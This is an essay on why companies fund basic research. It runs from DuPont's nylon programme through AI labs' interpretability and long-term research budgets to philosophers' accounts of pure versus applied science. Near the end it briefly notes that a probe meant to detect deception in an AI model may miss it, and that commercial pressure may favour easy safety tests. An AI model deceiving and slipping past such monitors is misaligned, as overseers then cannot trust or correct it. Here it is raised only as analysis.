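Wallace Carothers, who taught organic chemistry at Harvard, was one of those who hesitated, but he accepted once DuPont convinced him that he could work on whatever interested him and would have plenty of money for equipment. DuPont paid him $6,000 a year, nearly twice his Harvard salary, so he did not have to take a pay cut to get freedom. This is consistent with Stern, since DuPont might have had to offer even more for a job with less freedom, and Carothers might not have taken such a job at all.

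Carothers started in February 1928 and chose to study polymers, the materials that include rubber and cotton. Many chemists thought polymers were clumps of small molecules held together by some unknown force. The German chemist Hermann Staudinger thought they were very long molecules with ordinary chemical bonds. Carothers tested Staudinger's idea by trying to build such molecules from small ones with a reactive group at each end, which would join into a chain. Each new link released water, which seemed to limit the length of the chains, so his group removed it with a recently invented molecular still. In April 1930 his associate Julian Hill dipped a glass rod into the resulting polyester and pulled out a fibre. Once cool, it could be stretched into a strong, elastic thread. But these early polyesters melted in boiling water, which made them impractical for clothes that needed washing.

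By then Elmer Bolton had taken over from Stine, and he wanted research aimed at clearly defined applications. He had asked Carothers to study polymers made from acetylene, and in March 1930 this work led by accident to neoprene, a synthetic rubber. Work on synthetic fibres had stopped by 1933, but Bolton persuaded Carothers to try again in 1934 with a different class of polymers, the polyamides. In February 1935 the group made the polyamide that became nylon. Carothers preferred another candidate, but Bolton chose this one because its ingredients were easier to produce.

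Turning nylon into a product then cost far more than the research had. By the time DuPont began building its first nylon plant in 1938, more than 230 chemists and engineers had worked on the project at a cost of $27m, enough to fund 90 years of pure research at Stine's original grant of $300,000 a year. DuPont sold $25m worth of nylon yarn in 1941 alone.

A patent let DuPont keep a large share of nylon's value, and the company did not license other producers until 1951. But it could not keep the science in the same way. Carothers and Hill had presented a paper on their long-chain polyesters in 1931, and Carothers and Paul Flory, whom DuPont hired in 1934, laid the foundations for theoretical methods that polymer scientists still use. Everyone who uses those methods benefits from DuPont's spending without paying for it, as Arrow would have predicted.

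Nylon is famous because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such research pays. Bolton turned towards applications years before nylon existed, so DuPont did not simply leave its scientists alone until a product appeared. Its executives' view of research had been changing for some time. They had at first seen it as important but not central to the company's strategy, according to *Science and Corporate Strategy*, Hounshell and Smith's history based on company records and interviews. By 1930 DuPont seems to have decided that free research was worth having only if somebody also looked for uses for it, and the history of nylon gives that view some support.

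Other American companies besides DuPont also started doing basic research between the wars. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues investigated why in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, using data on individual firms from the 1920s and 1930s. They found that inventions increasingly relied on science while American universities lagged behind. Companies near the scientific frontier, especially large ones, were likely to invest in research if they depended on fields that were weak in American universities. AI labs are in a somewhat similar position. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need access to large models. If so, a university without them cannot do all of this research for a company. This reason for companies to do the research would weaken if universities got better access.

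Corporate interest in science later declined. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied this decline in *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015). An earlier draft concluded that large firms appear to value patents, the "golden eggs" of science, but not the goose, the ability to do science. Arrow's argument helps to explain why. A firm can own a patent, but its scientists can leave and its rivals can read their papers. An AI lab may likewise be tempted to fund only the research it can own and let others pay for the rest.

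### What AI labs may be buying

Stine's argument about recruitment readily applies to AI labs, which compete for researchers who could work at several of them. The savings might come from lower salaries, faster hiring or fewer resignations. One could test this by repeating Stern's comparison with AI researchers, looking at what different labs offered the same person and how much freedom each job allowed.

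A lab might also fund foundational research to train its researchers, but Arrow's problem applies here too. A junior researcher who learns to run experiments on large models can take that skill to a competitor, so the lab may pay for training that benefits someone else. The lab bears less of the cost if the researcher accepts a lower salary while learning.

Reputation can win customers as well as staff. Rosenberg suggested that basic research can signal competence to buyers in unusual markets, such as those where the government is the only customer. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI systems, especially for high-stakes uses, and treat a lack of understanding of how a system works as part of its cost. Such a rule would strengthen the signal, because interpretability research could help a company win contracts whether or not it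 improved the company's models. The memo concedes that agencies would need some way to rank companies' efforts and that doing so is currently hard, so until they had one they might well judge by reputation.

Foundational research may also give a lab influence over the rules it has to follow. The same memo relies on Amodei for its estimate of how long it will take to understand models reliably, and for the idea that companies should disclose how they use interpretability to test models. It also cites a call from AI companies for more investment in "basic science". A company's views about its own research can therefore end up in proposals for public money and purchasing rules that would favour companies doing such research. The memo shows only that people who write policy proposals turn to the labs for expertise, not that Amodei wrote with that in mind, and its proposals are far from becoming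 law.

### Does interpretability feed the hiring pipeline?

Participants in an online forum have debated whether AI companies favour mechanistic interpretability because it supplies them with engineers. One called this the main commercial incentive behind the research. He argued that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs better than any other branch of alignment research, so companies can later move them to work on making models more capable. He was also confident that a good number of young researchers choose the field to help their careers.

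In reply, another participant found it plausible that people enter interpretability to build their skills and then move to better-paid work. But this could happen without any company planning it, and he doubted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for interpretability to train future commercial staff.

The first participant then argued more specifically that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are happy to support internships, junior positions and mentoring in interpretability because these fit how they already find talent. He said the companies know how to judge this kind of work and expect the people they hire to be more likely to switch to capabilities research. The sceptic doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind thinks about interpretability hires this way, though he allowed that it might be one reason the company funds its safety team as a whole. He found it plausible that this was an explicit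 motive for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team.

They also discussed a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors newcomers to the field. The sceptic thought the company's employees simply had a lot of freedom in how they used their time. The other participant replied that staff had less freedom than before, and that the company would be less keen on the mentoring if machine-learning engineers respected the results less. Somebody else suggested that interpretability may attract engineers more than it creates them, because people who already like machine-learning engineering may be drawn to work that resembles it.

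Participants also disagreed about whether companies respond to benefits this indirect. One argued that companies usually neglect a benefit that is spread thinly and hard to trace to any particular project, and that people do the work as a labour of love. Another replied that successful companies often invest in hiring and culture in ways that take years to produce results. He added, more cynically, that safety research could help a company attract talent and look responsible to regulators. The reply was that even an excellent leader can have that kind of foresight about only a few parts of a company, while the rest go back to following short-term incentives.

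The participants were mostly relying on personal experience and guesswork. Records of how many interpretability researchers later moved to product or capabilities teams would help, especially alongside the same figures for other safety researchers. But a high number could mean either that companies plan these moves or that researchers take better jobs when they come up. Evidence of planning would have to come from how managers justify the positions, for example if they count later transfers as a success when they ask for next year's budget. The sceptic's more limited position seems the most reasonable for now: hiring may be part of why companies fund some junior positions, but nobody in the exchange showed that it explains why they fund interpretability.

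## What happens to this research when competition tightens?

Continuing to work on a question that may take ten years to answer is expensive when a rival has just released a better model and computing power is short. Labs' choices under that pressure are evidence of how much they value foundational research, though outsiders can easily misread them.

Outsiders rarely see a lab's research budget. They mostly see departures, reorganisations and anonymous complaints, and people who leave are more likely than people who stay to think that the company chose wrongly. A cut may also reflect a change in scientific judgement, as when Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy in 2025. Spending on long-term research can also rise while its share of the budget falls. If a lab's budget grows fivefold and the share for long-term work drops from 20 to 10 per cent, the lab spends two and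 a half times as much on that work as before.

### OpenAI narrows its bets

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The report, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, relies on ten current and former employees. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but that anyone doing it felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that for several months those who did not work on language models had often received none,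 or too few to test their ideas.

The evidence better supports the claim that OpenAI prioritized language models over all its other work, long-term or not, than the broader claim that research lost out to products. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected, even though they were making products, and research on language models can be as basic as any other research.

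The departures are mixed evidence too. Andrea Vallone led research on how models should behave, and people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Both complaints bear on OpenAI's priorities, but neither is about research into how AI systems work.

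Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after almost seven years. He had run the team behind o1 and o3, models that reason through a problem before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes his message to colleagues, where he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He was interested in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising.

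This decision may have been both scientific and commercial. Pachocki might have doubted Tworek's approach in any year, but a chief scientist with spare computing power can let a colleague try an idea he doubts. When computing power is short, his doubt is enough to stop the work. Competition can therefore reduce the variety of a lab's research without anybody deciding that long-term research matters less.

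OpenAI has backed unpopular ideas before. In the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen recalled that the company's work on reasoning was hard to get going. Colleagues asked why they should do something new "when you have a machine that works". Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, among others, with the conviction to push on, so it is hard to attribute Pachocki's refusal to a general dislike of risky research. But a lab that funded only ideas most of its staff already believed in could miss work like this.

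### What "foundational" covers in Chen's reply

Chen rejected the Financial Times' account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects on questions "beyond any single product".

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 allow a partial check of Chen's claim. *OpenAI spending hit $34 billion last year ahead of planned IPO* (Tanna, 2026) reports that about $19bn of the $34bn went to research and development. Foundational research would have received more than $17bn, or about nine-tenths of the research and development budget, if Chen meant a majority of all spending, but only a little over $9.5bn if he meant a majority of that budget. Either is possible, depending on how much of the work he counts as foundational.

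Chen seems to count a lot of work as foundational. In the cooking interview he described three main areas of research: pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge of the world; reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason with that knowledge; and alignment and post-training. In each area, OpenAI both scales up its main line of work and looks for new ideas. Pre-training improves everything OpenAI builds on its language models, so it easily passes the test of going "beyond any single product". But scaling up a known method to release a better model is what the OECD calls experimental development. Chen's claim is much easier to believe if "foundational" includes training the next ChatGPT model.

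The hundreds of projects do not settle the matter either, because a project can be tiny. Chen said in June that OpenAI was "really focusing our bets" and being a little more directive about computing power. Each research organisation commits to perhaps three to five big bets, which he spends most of the interview discussing, and its managers can also spend flexible pools on ideas they believe in. This sounds like a more favourable description of what the employees had complained about. An unfashionable project would probably have to rely on those pools, and Chen did not say how large they are.

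Other OpenAI leaders describe long-term research as protected. According to a summary by the blogger Chiang, Pachocki says that the company deliberately reserves computing power for it. Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* quotes Fidji Simo, then head of product, as saying that Pachocki and Chen set the research direction "for the long run". She said that after months of work, a researcher would message her with a result and ask how she would use it in ChatGPT or business products. On this account, OpenAI doesn't plan the research around a product but expects one to follow fairly quickly. That is foundational research of a sort, although this approach would not suit a question with no visible use for ten years.

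OpenAI narrowed its work further during 2026. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counted at least 11 departures of senior executives and project leaders between April and mid-July. It reports that OpenAI had downgraded or closed exploratory projects in video, hardware and AI for science, while putting more into sales to businesses. Video and hardware are product lines, so OpenAI again seems to be concentrating its work rather than retreating from research itself. Fortune (2026) reported in June that when OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares, Altman still named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three big goals.

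In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, the change would be weak evidence about OpenAI's commitment to foundational work, because testing models for specific dangers is applied research.

Tworek has founded his own lab, Core Automation. The Decoder reports that it is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning. By August it was seeking up to $500m, according to Axios (2026). If its approach works, that will be some evidence that OpenAI was wrong to turn it down, but not that OpenAI did so for commercial reasons.

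### What research costs when customers are waiting

Anthropic's finances, which it published in October 2026 in its share-sale filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), show how the pressure works. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. Interpretability experiments therefore use chips that could have been serving customers.

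The revenue that Anthropic gives up by keeping chips for research has probably risen several times over. In the first half of 2025, it took in $1.16bn and spent $1.02bn on computing power to serve customers, or about $1.14 of revenue for every dollar spent. A year later, it took in $16.29bn and spent $2.38bn, or about $6.84 for every dollar. These are averages, and the customers it could not serve might have paid less.

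Anthropic devoted a growing share of its computing budget to training, research and internal use rather than serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that these uses accounted for at least $5.93bn in the first half of 2026, or about 66 per cent of the company's computing costs, up from $1.20bn, or about 52 per cent, a year earlier. The estimate combines training new models with research into how existing ones work, and Anthropic does not disclose the split, so the amount spent on interpretability is unknown.

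### A promise, a round of job cuts and an embargo

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it had never received the promised amount.

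OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured "to date" in July 2023, which was a fixed amount. Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Just Filed for IPO and the 2026 Math Is Brutal* (2026) describes the pledge as 20 per cent of OpenAI's "compute capacity", which suggests a share that would grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 2,000 over the next four years. It could keep its promise with 20 units, or 1 per cent of what it used. OpenAI reportedly did not deliver even this fixed amount, but nobody outside could check, because it published no schedule and no record of what the team received.

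The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described the company's support for alignment research more favorably than Leike had. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024, three months after Leike's complaint, to concentrate on alignment. He said he was not leaving over a lack of support for that research and called OpenAI's leaders "very committed to investing in this area" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). As a departing founder, he had good reasons to be polite. OpenAI may also have been generous with alignment work that improved its current models and less so with Leike's longer-term problem, in which case both men described their own experience accurately.

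A company that wants to move fast may find a long-term research laboratory inconvenient even when it can easily afford one. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, the fundamental research laboratory that Yann LeCun founded in 2013 and that had long published its work openly. Money was clearly not the constraint, since Meta was spending very heavily to catch up with its rivals. It spared the new group that was building its next models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

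LeCun announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he and Meta also disagreed about the science, much as Tworek and Pachocki did. His new lab, AMI Labs, works on systems that understand the physical world, and Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that the lab raised about $1bn in March 2026. LeCun's research continues with funding from outside Meta.

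In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Google had reason to regret its earlier openness, since in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. An embargo lets a lab keep more of the value of its discoveries, which by Nelson and Arrow's reasoning should make it more willing to fund the research behind them. But outside researchers learn of the results later or not at all, and the lab is also worse off if scientists who want to publish go elsewhere.

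### What neolab investors are buying

Tworek and LeCun both took their ideas to neolabs, which have no chatbot to defend and no customers competing with researchers for chips. The 29 neolabs that The Economist counted had raised $23bn between them, according to Singh. At least 19 of them had nothing to sell, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

Not all of this money is for foundational research. Mint counts Humans& and Reflection AI as neolabs, but both have fairly definite products in mind. Humans& raised $480m to build AI that helps people collaborate, and Reflection AI raised $2bn to build an open-source model.

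Flapping Airplanes is further from the market. It raised $180m in January 2026, when it had 11 employees. The company estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data to learn than current AI models do, according to The Decoder. Closing that gap might mean replacing gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train nearly every neural network. How to learn from so much less data is a basic question, and the answer would interest people with no commercial aims.

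Investors could profit from Flapping Airplanes' research because the company plans to sell its technology once it works. Co-founder Asher Spector said in Ámbito that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of chips and data, so even a 10 per cent improvement in what each chip can do would be worth a lot. With that improvement, a customer with Anthropic's computing bill of $8.95bn for half a year could do the same work for about $800m less. Ámbito explains that the technology could go into many other companies' systems, so investors do not need to know which application will succeed.

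Safe Superintelligence asks investors for more patience than Flapping Airplanes does, because it plans only one product and may earn nothing from partial success. Flapping Airplanes would have something to sell after a modest gain in efficiency. Investors have nevertheless put a reported $8bn into Safe Superintelligence, over a third of The Economist's $23bn total if that total includes all of it.

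### Paying in stages

Investors provided the $8bn in stages. Safe Superintelligence raised $1bn within four months of its launch in June 2024, had raised a total of $3bn by January 2026, and later received another $5bn from the chipmaker Nvidia. Flapping Airplanes raised $180m, then another $1bn a few months later. Funding a lab in stages lets investors wait for evidence before committing larger sums, which can justify an investment that would be a bad bet if made all at once.

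Suppose a research programme costs $1bn and has a 5 per cent chance of creating a company worth $15bn. The expected value is 0.05 × $15bn = $750m, so an investor who had to pay the full cost at the start would decline. Now suppose the first $200m shows whether the idea is promising. The idea has a 20 per cent chance of proving promising and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of success, so the overall chance is still 5 per cent. But the investor pays the remaining $800m only if the idea is promising, so the expected cost falls to $200m + 0.2 × $800m = $360m, well below the expected value.

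Staged funding makes financial sense only if investors can learn something useful from the first stage. An idea for training models on less data can show promise on a small model. It is much less clear what early evidence would show that a lab is on the way to a safe superintelligence, and investors who cannot judge the research may rely on the founder's reputation or on what other investors are paying. Ámbito notes that scientific credentials are strong signals in these deals. Staged funding also brings back some of the pressure that researchers left the large labs to escape, because a team that needs more money in a year has a reason to choose work that will look good by then.

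### No product yet

A lab with no product now can still have a commercial aim. Neolab investors expect a return, and a founder who accepts their money has agreed to look for one, even if his own motive is curiosity. Sutskever promises unusually little. When he described his plans on a podcast in November 2025, he did not say that they would lead to a breakthrough or any revenue. But his investors own shares, which will be worth little if the company never earns anything.

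Ashu Garg of the investment firm Foundation Capital told Mint that the vast majority of neolabs would end up with something only slightly better than the alternatives, which he thought would not matter commercially. Their research might still be useful to science even if their investors lost money. For example, a lab could discover why a popular idea about learning fails, which would help other researchers in the field.

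Neolabs also face competition from the large labs, because they need the same people. Mint reports that the heads of the largest technology companies have offered some AI experts more than $300m. Thinking Machines Lab lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Flapping Airplanes tries to avoid this competition by recruiting people who would otherwise have started a doctorate. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist who raised $50m for his own neolab, has seen more turnover in academia than at any time in his decade of teaching. He expects fewer people to take academic jobs and train the next generation of researchers.

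## How have philosophers separated pure from applied science?

Mark Chen claims that most of OpenAI's computing power goes to foundational research. Whether that is true depends on where such research ends and product work begins. Scientists and philosophers have argued about that boundary since the nineteenth century, usually while also arguing about who should fund and direct science.

### Reasons, motives and uses

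In August 1883 the American physicist Henry Rowland, in *A Plea for Pure Science*, complained that his countrymen confused science with its applications. A cook who invents a good new dish benefits the world, he said, but nobody calls the cook a chemist. His main example was gunpowder. People in China had known for centuries that it explodes, and he thought they could have developed chemistry if they had asked why. "The reasons constitute pure science," he said. He went on to call the Chinese barbarians, and his claim that they never looked for reasons is prejudice. But his distinction between science and its applications does not depend on that claim, and it fits AI quite well. Engineers know that training a large network works, and a theory of deep learning would explain why.

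Rowland also separated pure from applied science by motive. He praised the few who studied nature out of love for it, and said that professors who spent their time on commercial work should call themselves consulting chemists. Classifying research by motive can give a different result from classifying it by whether it finds reasons. A company researcher who discovers why a network generalises has found a reason, even if she did the work for money.

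In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the educator Abraham Flexner (1939) distinguished pure from applied science by the scientist's motive. He recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman named Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had been inevitable and that the real credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither man had considered how his work might be used.

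Flexner argued that research driven by curiosity produces more practical benefit in the long run than research aimed at such benefit. He also made a separate claim, that knowledge needs no practical benefit to justify it, any more than a symphony does. He admitted that free research would waste some "precious dollars", and he did not justify Einstein's or Rutherford's work by its later uses. Useless discoveries might therefore count against his first claim, but they would not refute the second.

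Some of his own examples also count against the first claim. He wrote that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come about if Louis Pasteur, Paul Ehrlich and their colleagues had been preoccupied with use. But he also described how Pasteur worked on the problems of French vineyards and brewers and drew far-reaching theory from them, and how Ehrlich searched persistently for a treatment for syphilis. He even traced the mathematics of probability to people who wanted to understand gambling.

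### Bush and the linear model

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed American research during the Second World War. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) advised the President that the government should pay for basic research in peacetime, mostly in universities. Congress set up the US National Science Foundation five years later, and the foundation has since reissued the report (NSF, 2023).

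Bush called basic research "scientific capital" because new products and processes depend on new principles that only basic research can supply. He trusted industry to apply new knowledge, because it could make money doing so, but thought basic research was "essentially noncommercial in nature". Nelson and Arrow later developed an economic theory to support this view. According to Bush's figures, research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140m to $309m between 1930 and 1940. Spending by universities, colleges and research institutes rose only from about $25m to $36m.

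The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, reduced Bush's view of research to two principles: scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and basic research sets the pace of technological progress. Stokes points out that Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws, not by the first principle. Bush also feared that applied work would drive out pure work wherever people tried to mix them. These ideas were politically useful after the war, when scientists hoped to keep the government's money while escaping its control, because they could argue that research is most useful when nobody steers it towards a use. Bush's plan for a single powerful research foundation failed, but his ideas about research caught on.

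Those ideas became known as the linear model:

basic research → applied research → development → production

The model combines several claims that can be true or false separately. These include the claims that new technology needs earlier basic research, that basic research will lead to technology given enough money and time, and that influence runs only from basic research to technology. Stokes had a good counterexample to the last claim. Irving Langmuir, a scientist at General Electric, became fascinated by the surfaces of the company's electronic components, which were of a kind no scientist had seen until industry made them. He worked out their physics, which won him a Nobel Prize and led to patents that protected General Electric's market position for years. Stokes instead saw science and technology as often developing separately but sometimes changing each other's course.

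Historians disagree about whether anyone ever held the linear model in its simple form. In *"The linear model" did not exist* (2004), David Edgerton argued that critics had largely created the model because they needed something crude to improve on, and that Bush was defending a kind of research rather than explaining where all innovation comes from. Benoît Godin (2006) thought the model was real but had no single author. In his account, scientists contributed the step from basic to applied research, people who studied industrial management added development, and economists added production and the spread of new products. Official statistics then helped keep the model in use because governments were already counting research under those headings.

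Bush made the strong claim that the new knowledge behind better medicine, products and weapons comes only from basic research. But he also wrote that the benefits reach industries unequally and at different speeds, and that some small firms never get any, so he did not think basic research led automatically to products. A lab that defends foundational research today needs only some of that research to be useful eventually, which is compatible with Langmuir's story.

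### Who should choose the questions?

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted society to direct science consciously towards its needs. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) listed starvation, disease, slavery and war as evils that people could now remedy, and thought science could not be called properly applied until they were gone. He proposed judging science by whether the changes it brought met human and social needs. As a Marxist, he also believed that science could not develop fully under capitalism. His book of the same title, published the next year (Bernal, 1939), still separates fundamental from technical research in a map of the sciences.

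In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) thought that guiding science towards social benefit was impossible. He compared scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as they can. If the helpers share out the pieces and work alone, few of the pieces in any one pile will fit together. If one person directs every move, the group can do no better than that person. They do best by working in sight of one another, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next one that now fits. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate in the same way, by responding to one another's published results.

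He also argued that nobody can steer research towards distant uses, because nobody can foresee them. On a BBC discussion programme in January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell could not think of any technical use for the theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. This is good evidence that experts can miss a use that is only months away. It is weaker evidence against directing research at an existing problem, since the bomb came out of a directed wartime programme that, as Stokes notes, included basic nuclear science.

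Polanyi gave another example from 1945, when a British funding committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. He helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial, and the universities hardly noticed the results. He concluded that no central authority could improve on scientists' own choices. But the Royal Society could only make recommendations, so its failure is weak evidence about planners who control a budget.

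Bernal, like Polanyi, thought that scientists cooperate willingly, guided by "Not orders, but advice". They disagreed about who should set the goal. As the philosopher Márta Fehér explains, Polanyi held that pure science aims only at truth and that nobody should measure its worth in profits, while applied science aims at useful knowledge. He thought the state should pay for science as a whole, and Fehér quotes him as leaving its administration to scientific opinion. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, finds an unresolved tension between Polanyi's descriptions of science as a traditional community and as a marketplace of ideas.

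Polanyi excluded industrial laboratories from his argument, so it does not transfer directly to AI companies. He wrote, however, that it makes no difference whether research money is public or private, as long as scientific opinion guides each grant. That condition is hard for a company to meet. When OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, they are like puzzle helpers who need permission to place a piece, even if the executives are good scientists themselves. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on some papers creates a different problem, because it hides part of the puzzle from everyone else.

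### Stokes's two questions

Stokes thought it was a mistake to place research on a single line from basic to applied. Pasteur cared deeply about both understanding and use, so he would belong at both ends. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two axes, one for whether a quest for fundamental understanding motivates the research and the other for whether practical use does.

| | No considerations of use | Considerations of use |
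|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Left unnamed | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he worked out his model of the atom. Pasteur helped to found microbiology while dealing with diseased silkworms, anthrax in cattle, spoiled wine and rabies. Stokes says that every study Pasteur did in his mature years was applied, which is hard to reconcile with Flexner's claim that thoughts of use would have ruined such work. Edison, by contrast, noticed an odd effect one night while heating a filament in a vacuum, wrote it in his notebook and went back to electric lighting. According to Rosenberg, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about it.

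In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes placed curiosity about particular things in the unnamed cell, such as the curiosity of bird-watchers who carefully record species. Some feature-mapping may belong there too, if a researcher collects features because they are interesting, without asking a general question about how models work.

The scheme improves on the line, but it treats a use expected next month the same as one expected in 30 years. It also doesn't record whether anyone outside the company can read the results, or whether the intended use is good. Stokes accepted that the answers to the scheme's two questions are matters of degree, and that he used yes or no because people like dichotomies. He was also not entirely clear about what it means for a purpose to "inspire" research. Sometimes he writes of the researcher's motives, and sometimes of whatever influences the course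 of the work. These can differ, since a chemist may hope to cure cancer and still choose every experiment for its theoretical interest.

### Is there a distinction worth keeping?

In *Technology as Applied Science* (1966), Mario Bunge looked for the difference in the knowledge itself. He distinguished laws, which describe how things behave, from rules, which prescribe what to do. For example, it is a law that iron loses its magnetism above about 770°C, and the corresponding rule is to heat iron above that temperature to demagnetise it. In general, a law of the form "if A, then B" can support a rule of the form "to get B, do A". Unlike a law, a rule is not true or false, only effective or ineffective.

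Bunge warned against treating a rule's success as proof of the theory behind it. A method can work in practice despite errors that would refute a theory, and it may succeed for reasons its inventors have misunderstood. This applies to steering, where researchers add a pattern to a model's activations. "To make the model more polite, add this pattern" may be an effective rule even if the researchers are wrong about what the pattern represents. To find out what it represents, they have to test predictions that would fail under a rival explanation.

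Nils Roll-Hansen defended the distinction on political grounds. In his view, applied research succeeds when it helps solve a problem set by a client, such as a government or company, while basic research succeeds when it finds phenomena or ideas of general interest, and other specialists must judge whether it has. Merging the two gives whoever pays for practical results authority over what counts as true. Roll-Hansen had an extreme case in mind, having written a history of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and rose to power by promising better harvests.

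Heather Douglas would rather drop the distinction. In *Pure science and the problem of progress* (2014), she argued that it has made scientific progress harder to understand. If progress belongs to pure science, and pure science consists of theories, it is hard to see how science progresses when scientists keep discarding their theories. Thomas Kuhn had made this problem famous with his account of scientific revolutions. Douglas proposed that progress consists in a growing capacity to predict, control and intervene in the world. People usually keep that capacity when scientists abandon a theory. Engineers can still use Newton's equations to build bridges, although physicists no longer think those equations are exactly right. Philip Kitcher is also sceptical of a sharp line and has attacked what he calls the "myth of purity".

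AI is an awkward case for Douglas's proposal. Developers have become far better at producing capable models, but their understanding of those models has not kept up. By her measure, that is still a good deal of scientific progress. Rowland would have said that developers still lacked the reasons why the models work. A defender of Douglas could make the mostly convincing reply that better understanding would bring further control, because it helps people anticipate and repair failures.

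Douglas's measure of progress weakens the case for treating understanding and control as competing aims, but it does not address Roll-Hansen's concern about who judges the work. A company could accept that measure and still let outside specialists assess its research.

### Can industrial research meet high standards?

In *Design Rules* (2006), Torsten Wilholt concluded that industrial researchers studying giant magnetoresistance in the 1990s produced reliable and interesting knowledge. He was testing the common worry that research done for profit will be hasty, shallow or biased. Giant magnetoresistance is an effect in which the electrical resistance of a stack of very thin layers changes sharply in a magnetic field. Companies wanted to use it to read data from hard disks, and their researchers were under heavy pressure to produce something that worked. Trying every possible stack would have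 taken too long, so they needed general relationships between the make-up of the layers and the size of the effect.

Martin Carrier was also cautiously optimistic about applied research. He accepted that applied researchers may settle for a relationship that holds in their own setting without fitting it into a wider theory. But he thought the need for practical success gives them a reason to care about causes, since a device built on a misunderstood cause is likely to fail when conditions change. Practical problems can also raise new theoretical questions, as they did for Langmuir.

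Wilholt later described a much worse case. Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen, used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, so they were likely to find no harm even if the chemical harms people. In his earlier case, customers would notice if a disk drive misread data, so the manufacturer had to find out the truth. But a probe meant to detect deception in an AI model may miss it without anyone noticing, and a company that wants to release the model has some reason to choose an easy test. Commercial pressure is therefore a better safeguard for research on making models capable than for research on showing that they are safe.

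### Three AI projects in Stokes's scheme

Mapping the features in a model looks like Pasteur's kind of research, because the researchers want to know how the model represents concepts and also hope to find dangerous ones. Building a monitoring probe looks like Edison's, because the team needs an alarm that works. Proving a theorem about training looks like Bohr's.

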